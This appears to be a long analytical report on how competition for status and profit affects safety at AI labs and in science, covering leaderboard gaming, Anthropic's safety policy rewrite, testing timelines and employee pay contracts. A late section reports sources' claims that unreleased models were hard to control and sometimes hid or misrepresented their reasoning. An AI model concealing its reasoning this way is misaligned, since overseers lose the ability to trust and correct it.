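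A status good is something people value for the rank it gives them, such as being the first to build a technology or having the best model in the world, so one party's gain is another's loss. If two AI companies each earn $10 billion a year and the market doubles, both can earn $20 billion, but still only one of them can have the best model.

A founder might still accept second place for enough money. The amount required probably rises as the founder gets richer, since another billion dollars matters less to somebody who already has several. The pledge by Anthropic's founders to donate 80% of their equity reduces their financial gain from the company's success, but not the reputation they would gain from leading the firm that came first.

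### Signs of a status motive

The company with the top model often profits from its rank by attracting customers, investors and recruits, so even a company that cared only about profit would spend heavily to be first. Better evidence of rivalry for status comes from cases where the choice that improves a company's rank isn't the more profitable one. Suppose a company expects the same profit whether it releases a model in March, after skipping eight weeks of tests, or in May, after completing them. If it chooses March because a rival plans to release in April, profit doesn't explain the choice.

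| Situation | Someone who wants profit | Someone who wants status |
|---|---|---|
| Coming second would earn as much as coming first | Takes the extra time | Still pays to be first |
| Nobody outside will learn who was ahead | Still values a lead that cuts costs or improves the product | Loses most of the reason to lead |
| A joint project would raise both sides' profits | Joins | May refuse to share the credit |
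| A rival succeeds in a market where the company sells nothing | Barely reacts | Speeds up, or disputes the achievement |

Each of these signs can mislead. A company that pays to be first may be seeking profit, in the mistaken belief that coming second earns much less. A company that turns down a joint project may do so because it distrusts the partner. Outsiders also rarely see the profit forecasts they would need to apply the first sign.

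### Races between structural biologists

Rivalry for status is easier to tell apart from the pursuit of profit in academic science, because researchers seldom sell their discoveries. In *Race to the Bottom*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) call credit for new ideas "the primary currency of scientific careers". But credit also leads to grants and promotion, so even here the wish for status is mixed with material interests.

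Hill and Stein model two scientists who have the same idea and cannot see each other's progress. Each first decides how much to invest in getting the project started, and a larger investment makes success at this stage more likely. A scientist who gets started then chooses how long to work before publishing, m, in order to maximise

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

P is the project's potential, the credit a perfect answer would earn. Q(m) is the quality of the work, which improves with time but by less and less. The first term discounts later credit at rate r. π is the chance of publishing first, and a and b are the shares of credit for the first and second teams to publish. Waiting improves Q but lowers π, so a scientist with a likely rival publishes sooner and does worse work than one without a rival.

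P multiplies the whole expression, so it doesn't directly affect the best time to publish. It affects timing indirectly, because both scientists invest more in more promising projects, and each is then more likely to have a rival. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush the most important work.

Hill and Stein tested this with the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. To find a shape, a biologist usually grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. The archive calculates or checks several measures of quality, so authors cannot inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three:

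- Resolution is the finest detail that the X-ray data can reveal.
- R-free measures how badly the model fits the roughly 10% of the data that the biologist set aside while building it.
- Ramachandran outliers are places where the protein's backbone bends at an implausible angle, which usually means an error.

They estimated each protein's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure, using only facts known beforehand, such as the protein's type, its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from around 6%. Biologists finished their structures about two and a half months faster, and the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

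Structures of promising proteins might be of lower quality because those proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, but size doesn't capture every difficulty. A more convincing check uses structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded teams that map many kinds of protein. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, against more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they have less reason to care about being first. Their structures of promising proteins were also of lower quality, but the drop was much smaller. If difficulty explains all of that drop, competition accounts for the remaining 0.4 standard deviations of the drop among other scientists. Hill and Stein consider that a cautious estimate, because the structural genomics groups may also care somewhat about being first.

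They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having a promising early result. Participants expected to finish in 11 months if they were told that a rival was very likely, and in 17 months if they were told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer quality checks, scoring 3.4% lower on that measure. Surveys in other sciences, from ecology to optics, mostly found the same pattern. These answers describe only what people say they would do, but the random assignment rules out the explanation that competitive projects are harder.

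Later scientists recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, but the best version took an average of 4.1 years to appear. Each repeat usually required a new crystal and a new experiment, and cost around $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since the archive opened in 1971. The low figure is based on about 19,000 repeats at $80,000 each, and the high figure on about 55,000 at $160,000. The high figure includes repeats that improved nothing, and some scientists may have returned to a protein because equipment had improved. The low figure is therefore safer to cite as a cost of racing, though it leaves out the cost of delays to later research, such as drug design.

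The comparison with structural genomics comes close to the counterfactual test because it shows how people in the same field work when less credit is at stake. It also shows that a race can lower quality even when no stock market or customers are involved.

### What losing a race costs

How much a scientist hurries depends on how much worse it is to come second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), an earlier study of the same archive, identified 1,611 races in which two or more teams had independently finished the same structure before any of them published it. The losers were only 2.6% less likely to publish, but they were 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals and received 21% fewer citations. The losing paper therefore received about 44% of the pair's combined citations. Losing had a modest effect on careers. Five years later,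 the losers were about 6% less likely to be adding structures to the archive, and their later work received 17% fewer citations.

Scientists expected much worse. In a survey of 915 structural biologists, the average respondent predicted a 59% loss of citations after being beaten, and a 25% chance of a rival beating them between submitting a paper and publishing it. Judging from the archive, that chance is about 3%.

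In the model, this pessimism could lead a scientist to stop work too soon. Suppose one more month of work would lower a scientist's chance of winning from 50% to 45% (these figures are invented). If the winner took all the credit, the extra month would reduce the scientist's expected credit by 10%. The reduction would be only 1.2% with the actual division of citations, but 4.2% with the division that the biologists expected. Someone who believed the survey's figure would therefore refuse an extra month that improved the work by 3%, even though it would be worthwhile. Publishing how much credit losers actually lose might slow a race a little, at least among people who race because they misjudge that loss.

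A lab's reputation also affected how much credit it got for coming first. Prominent labs received 66% of the citations when they beat obscure ones, but obscure labs received only 47% when they beat prominent ones.

### Longer publication lists

Competition for status could also lower standards without anybody deciding to rush. *More Papers, Not More Output* (Leibel, 2026) summarises a 2016 model by Smaldino and McElreath, who called this "the natural selection of bad science". Scientists with long publication lists win more grants, stay in academia and train the next generation. Large samples and careful checks take time, so scientists who insist on them publish less and are more likely to drop out. Fewer students then learn their methods, and quicker, weaker ones spread. This selection effect would occur even if every scientist sincerely believed in their own methods.

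The argument assumes that scientists now produce more papers and that each extra paper reduces the care they give to the others. Leibel tested the first assumption on more than 200,000 early-career researchers at Western institutions in five fields. After ten years, scientists who began publishing in the early 2010s had their names on 22% to 46% more papers than those who began in the late 1990s. But the number of authors per paper had risen by 39% to 62%. If 100 scientists write 100 papers with three authors each, the average scientist can list three papers. With five authors each, the average rises to five, though the group has still written only 100 papers.

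Leibel divided the credit for each paper among its authors and found that output per person had changed by between −9% and +8%, depending on the field. Across 16 versions of the analysis, no field showed a reliable increase, and the life sciences showed a reliable fall. A longer list of papers is therefore poor evidence that a scientist is cutting corners.

The study measures quantity, not quality, so it doesn't refute the selection model. Weak methods could spread while output per person stays level, for example if a typical paper now requires more work and scientists spend less time on checks. Hill and Stein's evidence is stronger on this point because the Protein Data Bank lets them measure the quality of each piece of work directly.

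### Climbing a chatbot ranking

AI companies compete for rank on the website Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site uses millions of these votes to score each model with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates a model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. Companies advertise high rankings, and the press reports them.

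In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena data on 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested several versions of a model privately and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to releasing its Llama 4 models. Each score depends partly on luck because it rests on a limited number of votes, so the best of many scores tends to be a lucky one.

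To show this, the team entered two identical copies of one model. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, so the gap between the identical copies was well within the range of chance. A company allowed to pick the higher score therefore gains from chance.

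The paper and Arena disagree about how much a developer gains by testing several versions and publishing the best score. The paper's simulations suggest 50 to 100 points, but its text gives 100 points for 10 versions and 50 for 20, although testing more versions should increase the gain. Arena replied that the spread of the simulated scores was arbitrary and unrelated to its site, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Both figures depend on how much the scores vary. If chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 10 points, which is about what the experiment's margins imply, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. With enough votes to halve that standard deviation, the gain falls to about 10 points. New votes after the release then gradually remove it.

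Collecting new votes doesn't remove the advantage of choosing a version that voters like. Arena regards this as a benefit because it helps companies find their best model. But according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), such votes tend to reward answers that seem helpful and do little to enforce accuracy, honesty or safety. A company that picks its release by votes may therefore pass over a safer version that pleases people less.

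Access to the votes and requests also matters. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the site's data. When the researchers trained a model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that this test uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote.

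Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, an AI company that competes in Arena's ranking, and they disclosed this. Arena depends on the companies that supply its models. It said its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any company could test models this way, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. Neither side denies that companies tested several versions and did not have to publish every score.

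Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, Arena marks a score from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. A company that wants a score published shortly before release must confirm in writing that the model is the one it will release. The site also lists the models it has retired. But companies may still test several versions privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had called for publishing every score and strictly limiting private versions, perhaps to three at a time, but the rules include neither change.

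The ranking shows that companies compete for rank, but it is weak evidence that they want rank for its own sake, because a high place also brings customers. The strongest hint that they do is how briefly some leads lasted. In November 2024 a Google model took first place, an OpenAI model replaced it six days later, and a new Google version retook first place the next day. One day at the top is unlikely to have earned OpenAI much money directly, but a company might reasonably expect the headlines to help it sell or recruit.

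### The lawsuit between OpenAI's founders

Private messages might reveal motives that a ranking can't. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later left, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for $150 billion, accusing them of abandoning the original non-profit mission for commercial gain. OpenAI answered that it needed far more capital than a charity could raise, and that Musk himself had supported commercial structures while he was involved. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the trial examined internal communications. In May 2026 the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case.

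The verdict therefore does not establish whether any founder wanted money, control or credit, or wanted to be first. It does not clear OpenAI's leaders of the motives Musk alleged or show that Musk sued out of rivalry.

Private notes and emails from such a case can be good evidence of what people wanted at the time, especially if they wrote them before any dispute and admitted something unflattering. But lawyers on each side choose the passages that help their client. An email sent during a negotiation may be a bargaining move, and a colleague's complaint that someone craves control shows only what the colleague believed. Even a founder who did want control might have wanted it for the money, for the prestige or to stop someone less careful from having it.

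A sentence such as "we have to get there first" is weak evidence of a status motive for the same reason. Suppose 70% of founders who mainly wanted status would write it, and so would 50% of those who mainly feared a reckless rival. A reader who had thought the two motives equally likely should then put the chance of the status motive at only about 58%. Even a clear admission of that motive from the company's early years would not show that it changed a decision to release a model many years later. Showing that would take evidence about the release itself, such as a record that managers cut a test short when they heard a rival's launch date.

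There is therefore little direct evidence that leaders of AI companies give up safety for status. The protein studies make the idea plausible, but their subjects are academics whose careers depend on credit far more than on sales.

### Status rivalry in a race model

We can work out what rivalry for status would do without knowing how strong the motive is. In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. A team that cares about losing rank as well as profit has a higher enmity, e, than one that cares only about profit. This extension and the numbers that follow are inferences from the model, not results in the 2013 paper.

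Suppose profit alone gives an e of 0.5 and the wish to be first adds 0.3, with μ = 1.

| What the teams mind losing | e | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Profit and status | 0.8 | 37.5% | 75% |
| Status only, after an agreement to share profits equally | 0.3 | 0% | 33% |

With two teams, the wish to be first makes an otherwise safe race dangerous. Sharing profits makes it safe again, because the remaining enmity is too weak to make cutting corners worthwhile. With five teams, the same agreement more than halves the risk but leaves a one-in-three chance of disaster, which sharing more money would not lower.

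The calculation treats status only as a reason to hurry. Leaders may also want to be known as careful, or fear being remembered for causing a catastrophe. The model leaves this out, because a team scores zero in a disaster no matter who caused it. If teams scored lower for causing a disaster than for suffering one caused by a rival, they would choose more safety at any level of enmity. This is part of the case for publicly ranking companies on safety.

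## Checking a release or a change of safety rules for commercial pressure

Models and experiments can suggest that competition makes people less careful, but they can't show whether it did so when a particular company released a model or rewrote its safety framework. Outsiders rarely see the meeting where executives made the decision. They can still learn a good deal from published rules, dates and test reports by taking six steps in order:

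1. Find the rule in force just before the decision, including its exceptions.
2. Date the decision against rivals' releases, funding rounds and large contracts.
3. Establish which tests the company ran and how long the testers had.
4. Identify who decided, and what they stood to gain or lose.
5. Write down the best innocent explanation, and what else would be true if it were correct.
6. Look for costly acts in the other direction, where the company gave up money or speed for safety.

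In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the safety framework it had introduced in 2023, and removed a commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. This is a good case to practise on because the company published both versions and explained the change at length.

### The rule that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's old safety promise was more complicated than the absolute pledge described in press accounts. The rule in force, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), listed capability thresholds and matched them with safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon, and the matching safeguards were called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a TIME article, describes the promise as a pledge never to train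 a system without a guarantee beforehand that the safety measures were adequate.

If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use quicker measures that gave the same assurance. If it had no such measures, it would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

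A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 policy had kept such an exception for an "extreme emergency", and the second version broadened it, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The board could also amend the whole policy.

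So Anthropic gave up a promise that it already had a way out of. Many people had taken the promise more seriously than the footnote warranted, partly because of what staff told them. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In the essay itself, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the policy's rewrite, concedes that it was easy to get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it.

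Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do. Most of the stronger measures for future models became recommendations to the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, in only two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The second is when all its competitors at that level can make such an argument and Anthropic's precautions are weaker than theirs.

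This reverses the burden of proof, because Anthropic previously needed a reckless rival to justify lowering its standards, and now it has to wait only if it has strong evidence about its rivals' safeguards. Karnofsky doubts that a company can learn that much about its competitors, and he expects these particular promises to do little good or harm.

The February change was also not the first loosening, as the policy's own change log shows.

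| Date | What Anthropic loosened | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allowed six months of improvements to a model, instead of three, before full tests were due | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing |
| March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Capability thresholds don't fall neatly into levels |
| May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risk |
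| February 2026 | Removed the commitment to pause alone | One company's pause could leave less careful rivals in front |

The May 2025 change took effect in the same month that Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model. The published reason was about the threat, but Karnofsky adds that stopping sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time the company had. A deadline may therefore have helped shape the standard, even if the argument about the threat was sound.

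Anthropic has kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company's list of versions shows three more between April and May 2026, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July. Anyone judging a later release needs the version that applied when that release happened.

### What else was happening in February 2026

Anthropic announced the new policy on Tuesday 24 February. Around that day, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to cancel a $200 million contract and put Anthropic on what amounted to a government blacklist unless it rolled back limits on military use of its models. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* calls the combination arguably chilling. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026), a CNN story, reports that it is unclear whether the two events are connected.

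There are two reasons to doubt that the ultimatum caused the change. The dispute with the Pentagon was about AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and dropping the promise to pause did not give the Pentagon either one. Karnofsky also began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum. The ultimatum could have affected when the change was announced, but it can't have prompted the rewrite.

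Anthropic was certainly under commercial pressure. It had released Claude Opus 4.6 early that month (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a week before the new policy, and its valuation had reached $380 billion. In the week of the Sonnet release, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, admitted the company struggled to balance safety with profits. But the policy's closeness to a launch is weak evidence of commercial influence, because Anthropic had two launches that month and almost any February date would have been within two weeks of one.

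It is more revealing to compare the date of the change with the date when the old rule would have started to constrain development. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models crossing the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed hackers at that point, and he saw no plausible way to provide it in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. Anthropic therefore removed the promise before keeping it would have required such a pause or slowdown.

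That timing is consistent with a company protecting its revenue. It is also consistent with Karnofsky's explanation that waiting until the last moment would have taught other developers that they could scrap a safety promise as soon as it became inconvenient.

### The tests behind the risk assessments

To check a policy change for commercial pressure, we can examine the assessments that would have triggered the old rule. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic had to judge whether the model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The model had already scored near the maximum on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

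METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the survey in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). On the most important question, the lowest answer available was a less than 50% chance that the model could do the job within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%. Employees read in the survey's introduction that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, but a heading described the abilities in question as ones "we don't expect to see", which METR thought might lead them to understate what the model could do.

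Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic then contacted those five and reported afterwards that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard, though it had only summaries of the conversations. Still, following up on only the worrying answers can move the result only toward finding that the model doesn't meet the threshold.

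METR found Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR based this on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a field of research. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, so the review's publication counts in the company's favour. But METR began work on 6 March, after the release and the policy change, so it could not have influenced either.

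The survey doesn't show that Anthropic dodged a pause. Crossing this threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic already had, and a written case that it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 explains that the company had already promised to write reports to that standard for its new frontier models, to avoid depending on subjective judgements of their abilities. Employees therefore had less reason to say "no" than they would have at the next threshold.

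Testing time was also a problem in biology. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. To find out whether the risk was high, it supported a large laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available before such studies finish. Fast releases can thus leave a company without enough evidence even if nobody cuts a test short.

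### Who made the change, and what they stood to lose

Under the old policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Slashdot's summary, Amodei and the board approved the new version unanimously.

Amodei is a founder, and a long pause could have cost him a great deal. A commenter on LessWrong complained that hardly anyone had mentioned this or Karnofsky's share in the financial interest through his wife. Karnofsky had also worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of such policies, so admitting that the original design was flawed reflected badly on him.

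His most useful admission is that the staff who assessed risks were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that a model had not crossed one of the next thresholds, because declaring that it had could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic. He adds that he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. The admission deserves more weight than the reassurance because it casts doubt on assessments that his own employer published. But it is only partly against his interest, since he uses it to argue for the change he wanted.

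### The best innocent explanation

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky gives another argument that would hold even if no competitor were close behind. If finding danger triggers a ruinous penalty, the people who assess danger have a reason not to find it. Removing the penalty should make their reports more honest. He also thinks that people work harder towards goals they can reach, and the old policy seemed to demand some that Anthropic couldn't reach. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

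Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later accepted it. They thought that if Anthropic had kept the promise, it would have either fallen behind or later used the escape clause, which would have rewarded it for arguing that its own contribution to the danger was small. They preferred that the company openly admit it wouldn't pause alone. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reporting.

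If concern for safety drove the change, we would expect Anthropic to have done several other things.

| What the innocent explanation predicts | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| Keep the safeguards already in place | Kept its ASL-3 protections |
| Report danger more openly | Promised a risk report every three to six months, covering some internal models as well as public ones |
| Let outsiders check those reports | Required outside review only for highly capable models with heavily redacted reports, but began trial reviews earlier |
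| Push harder for rules that bind every company | Took some steps, though Williams and Freund think its efforts lag behind its own argument |
| Make cheap promises that don't depend on rivals | Made a few, but set no minimum staffing or spending for its new safety goals |

Keeping the existing safeguards is weak evidence against commercial pressure, because a company that cared mainly about revenue might also have kept protections it had already paid for. It is harder to explain why the company left out promises that wouldn't let a reckless rival take the lead. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum number of staff for safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability. Karnofsky answers that a rigid promise can force a company to spend effort on the wrong thing. That objection is fair for a detailed technical standard, but weak for a board vote.

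The text of Anthropic's new policy settles part of the counterfactual test. The company will hold back a dangerous model if its rivals are far behind, but doesn't promise to if they are close. It could therefore make different decisions about the same model, with the same evidence of danger, depending on the competition. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, told TIME that the change was more about safety than competition, but also said that unilateral promises didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

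It's unclear whether Anthropic's leaders mainly feared losing money or losing influence over how the industry handles safety. A clear lead would remove both fears, so the policy text doesn't show which mattered more. A delay of a few weeks to a profitable product would be better evidence, because it costs sales immediately and barely affects who leads the field.

### What Anthropic gave up elsewhere

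In the week that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it was refusing to lift its limits on AI-controlled weapons and mass surveillance, as CP24 reports. The $200 million contract at stake was only about 0.05% of the company's valuation, but a blacklisting could have cost much more. The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders would keep some rules even when doing so cost the company money. It doesn't show that they would have accepted a pause lasting years, which would have cost far more.

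In October 2026 the critic Nathan Calvin listed things that Anthropic had done over the previous year that seemed at odds with its stated concern for safety. Amodei replied with a list of costly choices that favoured safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, compares the two:

- Calvin's list included $500 billion of deals for computing power, the new RSP, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law.
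- Amodei's included a delay to the Mythos model, strict filters against biological weapons, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for California's AI safety law, SB 53.

Amodei called the computing deals ordinary business and defended the RSP change as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill better. Mowshowitz agrees that the choices on Amodei's list were costly, but thinks Anthropic had to make several of them for other reasons.

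Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese companies is among the clearer sacrifices, since it means turning away paying customers. Its support for SB 53 is more ambiguous. Anthropic took a political risk, but it already published a safety framework, so a law requiring one would have been less of a burden for it than for a company without one.

The biological filters are one of Amodei's best examples of a costly choice, and they inconvenience customers when they block harmless requests. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very much like the RSP, because the work needed help from busy teams with other priorities. The filters are therefore partly a product of the old policy, which suggests that a firm requirement can get results, at least when the company can meet it.

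Overall, competition changed Anthropic's rule, on the company's own account. The evidence doesn't establish that its leaders changed the rule to make more money.

### Launches and rule changes at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI's safety framework, then five months old, called for tests of catastrophic risks. The Washington Post reported that July that staff had squeezed these tests into a single week, and that the company had invited employees to a launch party before testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. The early invitation is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than the short testing period, because a quick test can still stop a launch, but the invitation suggests that managers did not expect the tests to do so.

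In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster. That explanation is plausible for problems testers already know to look for, but less convincing for unfamiliar ones. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

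OpenAI also revised its framework that month. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI first confirms the danger has changed and announces the adjustment publicly. Critics saw this provision as a response to competition, and it plainly is one. But Anthropic had adopted a similar escape clause six months earlier, so the wording alone is poor evidence that OpenAI was less careful than Anthropic.

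Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. The late model card doesn't prove that the tests were late, but the public could use the experimental version during those weeks, and outsiders had no way to check that it had been tested.

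### The dispute over unreleased models

By late 2026, some of the most important decisions concerned unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, drew on more than two dozen sources. They said that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the unreleased models could be released safely. According to the sources, the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning.

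Some sources thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Researchers and employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits before safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of a recent model to allow for more security.

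Employees who hold shares could lose money if a release stalls, which makes their warnings more credible. But Mills's sources were anonymous, and two dozen people can't tell us what most of their colleagues think. Readers would need to know how many others saw the same test results and disagreed.

A company that withholds a model from the public may also give up less than it seems to. It loses sales, but it can still use the model for coding and research that help it build the next one. Anthropic's models already "lead" 26% of its AI development work, according to Calvin's list. Keeping a model internal could even help a company race, while the staff who use it remain exposed to whatever risks made it unfit for release.

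Delaying pretraining is a more convincing sacrifice, because it holds back the model itself. The old RSP would have required a pause in training if security fell below the necessary standard. If the delay came after February 2026, Anthropic chose to do something similar without being required to, which would be evidence against the fear that it had abandoned such pauses when it dropped the commitment. The strength of that evidence depends on how long the delay lasted and whether the computers were otherwise ready to start.

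## Weighing what company employees say and do not say

Employees see internal tests and meetings that never appear in a company's published record, so their testimony can be the best available evidence about a release. But AI companies pay their staff largely in shares, and the terms of those shares affect who leaves, when they leave and what they say afterwards.

### How pay rewards staying and keeping quiet

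Companies usually hand over promised shares gradually, and the shares vest when they become the employee's to keep. Suppose a researcher joins with a promise of $4 million in shares that vest evenly over four years, except that the first six months' shares vest together at the end of that period (the figures are invented). The researcher would leave with nothing after five months but with $500,000 after six. After two years, the researcher would keep $2 million and forfeit the rest. If the share price had tripled by then, the forfeited shares would be worth $6 million, so resigning costs employees most at the companies growing fastest.

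Speaking out after resigning risks much less, at least in shares. A former employee with $2 million of vested shares would lose $20,000 if a public warning knocked 1% off the price. Other consequences are harder to quantify. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so public criticism may rule out most future employers in the field, and any new employer will probably ask the previous one for a reference. Confidentiality duties also continue after the job ends, and whistleblower law lifts them only in part.

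The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year, though an average can hide a large gap between star researchers and everyone else. Two months earlier, current and former OpenAI staff had sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Before a company goes public, such sales are often the only way to turn its shares into cash, so whoever decides who may take part has leverage even over former employees who still hold shares.

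### OpenAI's departure contracts

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, quit in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or disclose the promise itself. Anyone who refused could lose vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, which put about 85% of his family's net worth at risk. He described the terms to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, whose report that May exposed the practice, which dated from 2019 or earlier.

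Sam Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to cancel vested shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and his signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless it had made the same promise to them. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included promises not to criticise the company. It said it had never tied these promises to vested shares and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

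OpenAI kept some of its leverage. Its contracts let it choose who could join a share sale, and critics were still pointing out in July 2025 that it had not given up this power. But in December 2025, according to the Wall Street Journal, it stopped making new staff wait six months for their first shares, so they give up less if they resign early. It probably made this change to attract recruits rather than to free critics.

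The date matters when reading older testimony. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee's silence was almost no evidence of contentment, because many had promised to stay silent and could not disclose the promise. Silence since then is somewhat stronger evidence.

### What Coxon and Robinson saw, and what they feared

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He had worked at Anthropic for four months, and staff had to stay for six before any shares vested, so he gave up his first shares by leaving when he did. In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he pointed out that he no longer gained anything from talking up Anthropic's value.

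Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but they are a poor explanation for his warning. Although damage to Anthropic could in principle raise their value, he accused both companies, and any limits that followed would probably apply to both.

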